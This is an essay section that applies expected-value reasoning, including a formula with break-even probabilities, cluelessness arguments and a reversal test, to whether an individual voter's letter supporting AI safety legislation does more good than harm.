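A good critic may show a voter that her letter could do harm, but almost any political act could, so she can't decide whether to send it on that basis alone. She also needs a rough idea of how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how it compares with the good the letter might do.

### A formula for a single act

A simple calculation needs five quantities:

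| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *d* | The chance that the act changes a policy outcome that matters for existential risk |
| *p* | The chance that the change is for the better |
| *B* | How much the change lowers existential risk if it is for the better |
| *H* | How much the change raises existential risk if it is for the worse |
| *k* | The expected harm the act does whether or not policy changes, such as backlash or lost credibility |

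The expected reduction in existential risk is

*d* × [*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*] − *k*.

Suppose first that *k* is zero. Then *d* multiplies everything else, so a tiny *d* makes the letter's expected effect tiny but can't turn a helpful letter into a harmful one. Whether the letter helps depends on the part in square brackets, which is positive when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

This break-even probability depends on what the letter asks for. If a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good, *p* has to be above 50%. Someone might think the possible harm of a ban is twice the possible benefit, because it might push development somewhere more dangerous, and then *p* has to be above 67%. For an audit law, the possible harm might be only a tenth of the benefit, which lowers the break-even point to 9%, so even a voter with serious doubts should write.

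Audits could still do some harm. In *Quotes*, a collection of recent warnings that safety work can backfire, the AI safety writer Wei Dai argues that solving the problems company leaders can already see brings forward the release of advanced AI, which leaves less time for the problems they can't see. An audit that checked only for familiar problems might have this effect.

The last term, *k*, matters because it doesn't automatically shrink when *d* does. Once it is included, the act helps only if

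*p* > (*H* + *k* / *d*) / (*B* + *H*).

Acts do worst on this test when many people notice them but they hardly ever change a law. A protester who chains himself to a company's gate, for example, may have a good chance of appearing on the evening news but almost no influence on legislation. But *k* can also be negative, because an act can do good without changing policy. A representative may learn something about her voters from a letter even if it never affects a vote.

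### One message to Congress

For a message asking a member of Congress to support a safety bill, the median estimate of *d* scaled up from Bergan's experiments is 1 in 2.2 million. That number is shaky, and the other values are invented for illustration: *p* is 0.7, *B* and *H* are both 0.1 of a percentage point, and *k* is zero.

The part in brackets is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1, which is 0.04 of a percentage point, or 4 in 10,000. Dividing by 2.2 million gives a reduction in existential risk of about 1.8 in 10 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the message saves about 1.5 lives in expectation. Changing *p* or *k* can reverse the result:

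| *p* | *k* | Change in existential risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | Falls by 1.8 in 10 billion | 1.5 saved |
| 0.45 | 0 | Rises by 0.5 in 10 billion | 0.4 lost |
| 0.7 | 1 in 10 billion | Falls by 0.8 in 10 billion | 0.7 saved |
| 0.7 | 2 in 10 billion | Rises by 0.2 in 10 billion | 0.1 lost |

If *k* is 1 in 10 billion, a million such messages would raise existential risk by 0.01 of a percentage point through annoyance and lost credibility alone. That seems too high for polite letters. Bergan found no sign that messages pushed legislators away from a bill, and public support for AI regulation grew in 2026 while people were campaigning for it. A *k* that high is more plausible for a campaign that sends letters in the names of people who barely agreed to them.

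The estimate of 1.5 lives saved is less reliable than the conclusion that the net effect is positive. The figure is proportional to *B* and *H*, and nobody has measured how much a federal law would change the risk of extinction. If the true effect were a thousandth as large, the message would save about 0.0015 of a life. That would still be a benefit with *k* at zero, but a value of *k* that was too small to matter before could now outweigh it. Counting future generations doesn't change whether the net effect is positive, because it multiplies the existential benefit and the existential harm by the same enormous number.

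### Whether the odds are better than even

The formula is only as accurate as the guess for *p*, and some people who have spent years on AI safety doubt that anyone can guess it well. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, later worked at Open Philanthropy, and now works at Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-chosen project could have a 60% chance of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49", meaning even closer to 50/50, but he still called AI safety a great cause.

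*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases Karnofsky's remark as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, which is more precise than what he said. Wiblin's question had grouped neutral results with harmful ones, and Karnofsky was talking about effects on humanity's whole future over billions of years. He agreed that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for someone with a smaller aim. But he came close to the paraphrase on policy, saying that most things that touch policy either concentrate power over AI or spread it out, so their chance of being negative approaches 50%.

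Karnofsky's remark also opens *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a LessWrong post of June 2026. The post's author wrote the list and quotes Karnofsky in support of some items. According to the list, bad regulation can easily make things worse, activists can polarise people against the cause, and weak safety work can create a false sense of security. The author still puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, but admits this guess could easily change.

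Campaigners get almost no feedback on *p*. Brinkman and colleagues distinguish a project's adoption from its effectiveness, and point out that people can have users, funding and admiring friends while making things worse, which they call hidden failure. ControlAI's 125 parliamentary signatures measure adoption, so they are some evidence about *d* but hardly any about *p*.

If *p* is only 0.51, the letter in the example saves about 0.07 of a life, and a *k* of 1 in 100 billion is enough to cancel that benefit. So the letter still has some value at near-even odds, but even a very small harmful side effect can outweigh it.

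Wiblin objected that doubling every kind of work should have a better than 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed, because luck averages out over many projects. If 10,000 independent projects each had a 51% chance of doing good, and successes and failures were equally large, the successes would outweigh the failures about 98% of the time. Form letters don't average out, because a million people who copy one template all ask for the same law. If one of them is wrong about it, they all are. Someone who funds campaigns can spread the risk by supporting groups that ask for different things, but a single voter can't do much except choose carefully what to ask for.

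### When reducing one danger increases another

Two people can agree about what a law would do and still disagree about whether it helps. A law that confines advanced AI to a few licensed projects might make loss of control less likely, because governments can watch a few projects more easily than many. It might also help a president or company head use AI to seize power permanently. Both outcomes are existential risks, since a permanent dictatorship could ruin humanity's prospects without killing anyone.

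In a conversation reproduced in *Quotes*, Wiblin says well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose the licensing rule cuts this risk by a tenth and adds two percentage points to the risk of a power grab. For someone who starts at 50%, the risk of losing control falls by five points, which outweighs the two points added, so the rule looks good. For someone who starts at 0.1%, it falls by only a hundredth of a point, so the rule looks terrible. They would agree about the rule only if both put the risk of losing control above 20%, or both put it below.

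A voter probably can't resolve such a wide disagreement by reading more, but she can look for a request that helps with one danger without making the other much worse, such as one for a duty to report serious incidents to the public as well as to ministers.

### When nobody can name the odds

The philosopher James Lenman raised a more general version of this worry in 2000. He argued that nobody can predict the long-run consequences of what they do, so theories that judge acts by their consequences fail. For example, a letter might delay a congressional aide by a few seconds on the way home, which could change which child somebody conceives, and that child or a descendant might become a dictator.

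Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts that effects like these are probably far larger than the ones people plan for, and that they are unlikely to cancel out in fact, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to drift away from zero. But for every story in which sending the letter produces a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not sending it does, so the two possibilities cancel in the expected value, even though only one of them can happen. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should bother anyone.

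Greaves's answer uses a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Its well-known flaw is that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has one colour, the chance that it is red is a half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", and much lower if you list every colour. Greaves concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be right, even if nobody has yet worked out which. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, goes further and argues that practical reasoning would collapse without the principle, even though nobody can defend it independently.

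A letter about AI raises a harder problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are real reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be better than the alternative's and real reasons to expect them to be worse, but no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving children may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad.

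A pause on AI has the same structure, since it might give researchers time but might also move development to a less careful country. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so a voter can't set *p* at 50% just because experts haven't settled the argument. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that even Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

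One response is to stop pretending that *p* is a single number. Suppose the voter can say only that it is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.7. Her message to Congress then has an expected value between 0.4 of a life lost and 1.5 saved. Greaves considers three rules for choosing in such cases:

- On the most permissive rule, an act is allowed unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. The voter may write or not, as she likes.
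- On the strictest rule, an act is allowed only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. Both writing and not writing are then wrong.
- On the third rule, there is no fact about whether she may write. Greaves thinks this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

None of these rules requires her to stay silent. If nobody can tell whether the letter would make the future better than silence would, nobody can tell whether silence would be better either, even though silence feels like the safe choice when the effects of acting are unclear.

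Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about these problems for the effective altruism community, takes the argument further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He says that many important consequences haven't occurred to us, so we can't put them in a formula. He concludes that people who care impartially about everyone, including future generations, can't say which strategy is better overall. According to Brinkman and colleagues, Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons.

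DiGiovanni may be right about the very distant future, but his argument also applies to bed nets, research and doing nothing, so it isn't a special objection to lobbying. Greaves points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most still manage to decide. A voter can also judge the letter by whether it would make people alive today safer over the next few decades. Wiblin thinks some safety work has roughly 60 to 40 odds of helping by that measure.

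Thinking in ranges is still useful because it shows when the exact value of *p* doesn't matter. If *B* and *H* are equal, the range from 0.45 to 0.7 includes the break-even point of 50%, so the voter can't tell whether to go ahead. If she asks for audits instead, and the possible harm is only a tenth as large as the benefit, the break-even point is 9% and the whole range is well above it. Changing the request may help her more than spending another month estimating *p*.

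### Writing now or waiting

She could also wait until she knows more. Suppose again that *p* is 0.7, that *B* and *H* are equal and that *k* is zero. Writing now is worth 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3) of what the letter would be worth if the law were certain to be good. If she waits and finds out for sure, she will write only in the 70% of cases where the law is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 on the same scale if the letter can still be useful by then. Waiting is therefore better if the letter has more than a 57% chance (0.4 ÷ 0.7) of still being useful.

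She is unlikely to find out for sure. If her new information is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 0.5, because she will sometimes support a bad law or miss a good one. Waiting then makes sense only if the letter has at least an 80% chance of still being useful. At a *p* of 0.45, she shouldn't write yet, and only new information could make the letter worth sending.

Much of the best information takes an afternoon to get. Reading a bill may show whether it would make safety research a crime, while another year of argument between Leicht and Soares may not settle anything. Waiting a few days to read the bill therefore makes sense, but waiting two years for experts to agree is much riskier, because by then the vote may be over and AI companies will be harder to regulate.

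A letter is also easier to correct than a law. A voter who changes her mind can write to her representative again, but people who help push a bill through at the last minute can't undo the law so easily.

Some campaigners try to avoid the choice by asking for powers that a government could use later if needed, such as Sobel's kill switch, which would let a minister shut down a data centre in an emergency. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that keeping options open is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A charity that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but nobody knows who will be in government then or what they will want. The kill switch at least came with oversight by Parliament and the courts. Anyone who asks for an emergency power should consider how the politician they trust least might use it, and ask for similar limits.

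### Whether it would be good to lobby the other way

One way to test a claim that lobbying does harm is to ask whether lobbying for the opposite would do good. If *p* is 0.45 and there are no side effects, a message supporting the bill loses 0.4 of a life in expectation, so a message opposing it should save 0.4. Anyone who tells a worried voter not to write because the bill is probably harmful should therefore want her to write against it, and if that idea horrifies them, they may not really believe the bill is harmful.

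Critics can pass this reversal test without opposing safety laws, because of *k*. Suppose a message on either side has a *k* of 1 in 10 billion. With the other numbers from the example, supporting the bill makes sense only if *p* is above 61%, and opposing it only if *p* is below 39%. Between those values, it is better to say nothing. Leicht's objection is of this kind. He worries that a mass movement would damage the cause's reputation, so he would like fewer such campaigns but has no reason to want safety bills defeated. Belrose objects to the policy itself, and she passes the test because she has argued publicly against a pause.

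By the same test, anyone who thinks that safety laws in general make extinction more likely would have to believe that Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, has been reducing that risk by opposing them. That could be true even if the network's motives are selfish. But few people who fear superintelligence seem to believe it, which suggests that most of their objections are to particular laws or to the way people campaign.

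There is one legitimate way to fail the test. Someone might think the first 10,000 emails about AI did good but the next 10,000 would only irritate people, and so oppose more lobbying without wishing there had been less. They should still be able to say roughly where the benefit runs out and why the present amount of lobbying happens to be about right.

### Taking risks when the outlook is bad

Pessimists sometimes argue that if humanity is heading for disaster anyway, it should welcome anything that makes the future less certain, because that creates some chance of a good outcome. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* calls AI governance work "high-variance", meaning that its results could be very good or very bad. It presents this as a warning, but on the pessimists' argument high variance counts in favour of the work.

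A simple model shows when they are right. Suppose humanity survives if its precautions reach a certain level. If we expect them to fall two units short, and our uncertainty (the standard deviation) is one unit, the chance of survival is about 2%. A campaign that doubles the uncertainty without changing the average raises that chance to 16%. But if we expect precautions to exceed the required level by two units, the same campaign lowers the chance from 98% to 84%.

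Someone who puts existential risk at 95% can lose at most five more percentage points, while the possible gain is much larger. Suppose a drastic bill would either cut the risk to 85% or make disaster certain. In the formula, *B* is then ten points and *H* is five, so the bill is worth supporting if *p* is above 33%. For someone who starts at 10%, a bill that would either cut the risk to 5% or double it to 20% is worth supporting only if *p* is above 67%. This helps explain why two people who have read the same bill can sincerely disagree about whether to support it.

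The argument works only if the pessimism is correct, which pessimists don't always admit. In the small model, someone who thinks the hopeful and gloomy versions are equally likely expects no gain from the shake-up, because she gains 14 points in one version and loses 14 in the other. The people most eager to gamble will also be the most pessimistic, and they may simply have made the largest mistake. This is another form of the unilateralist's curse, and the result affects everyone else too.

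Extinction may not be the worst outcome. Karnofsky guesses that a person who took over the world would be at least as bad as an AI that did, because a person is more likely than an AI to be vindictive and to want others to suffer. A desperate measure that prevented extinction by giving one government permanent control over everyone could therefore make things worse, even if we expected extinction without it.

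The argument also doesn't excuse sloppy campaigning. Wider uncertainty helps the pessimist only if the average outcome stays the same or falls only a little. A rude letter adds a little uncertainty, but mostly it makes the representative less likely to listen.

### Better uses of twenty minutes

A letter that does good in expectation could still be a poor use of time. A personal letter takes about 20 minutes, which one estimate values at $26. If a good health charity saves a life for every $5,000, a $26 donation saves about 0.005 of a life. The letter in the main example saves 1.5 lives, roughly 280 times as much.

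That comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the bill would change existential risk by 0.1 of a percentage point. If the true figure were 280 times smaller, the letter and the donation would be equally good. Many people would then prefer the donation, because they could be much more confident that it had helped somebody. Karnofsky suggests global poverty or farm animal welfare to people who want a smaller but more reliable benefit. He still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, largely because nobody can be sure whether their work on it helps. A donor who counted every future generation would face the same doubt about charity. Karnofsky thinks even bed nets would then be close to a coin toss between good and harm.

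The comparison matters most for people who have to choose. A foundation that spends a million dollars on a letter-writing campaign can't spend it on alignment research or bed nets, and a lawyer who joins ControlAI gives up other work. Most voters who write one letter give up only 20 minutes and can still make the donation. How they use that time matters more for them, because someone who spends ten minutes of it reading about what the bill would do will have a better estimate of *p* than someone who spends all 20 on the letter's wording.
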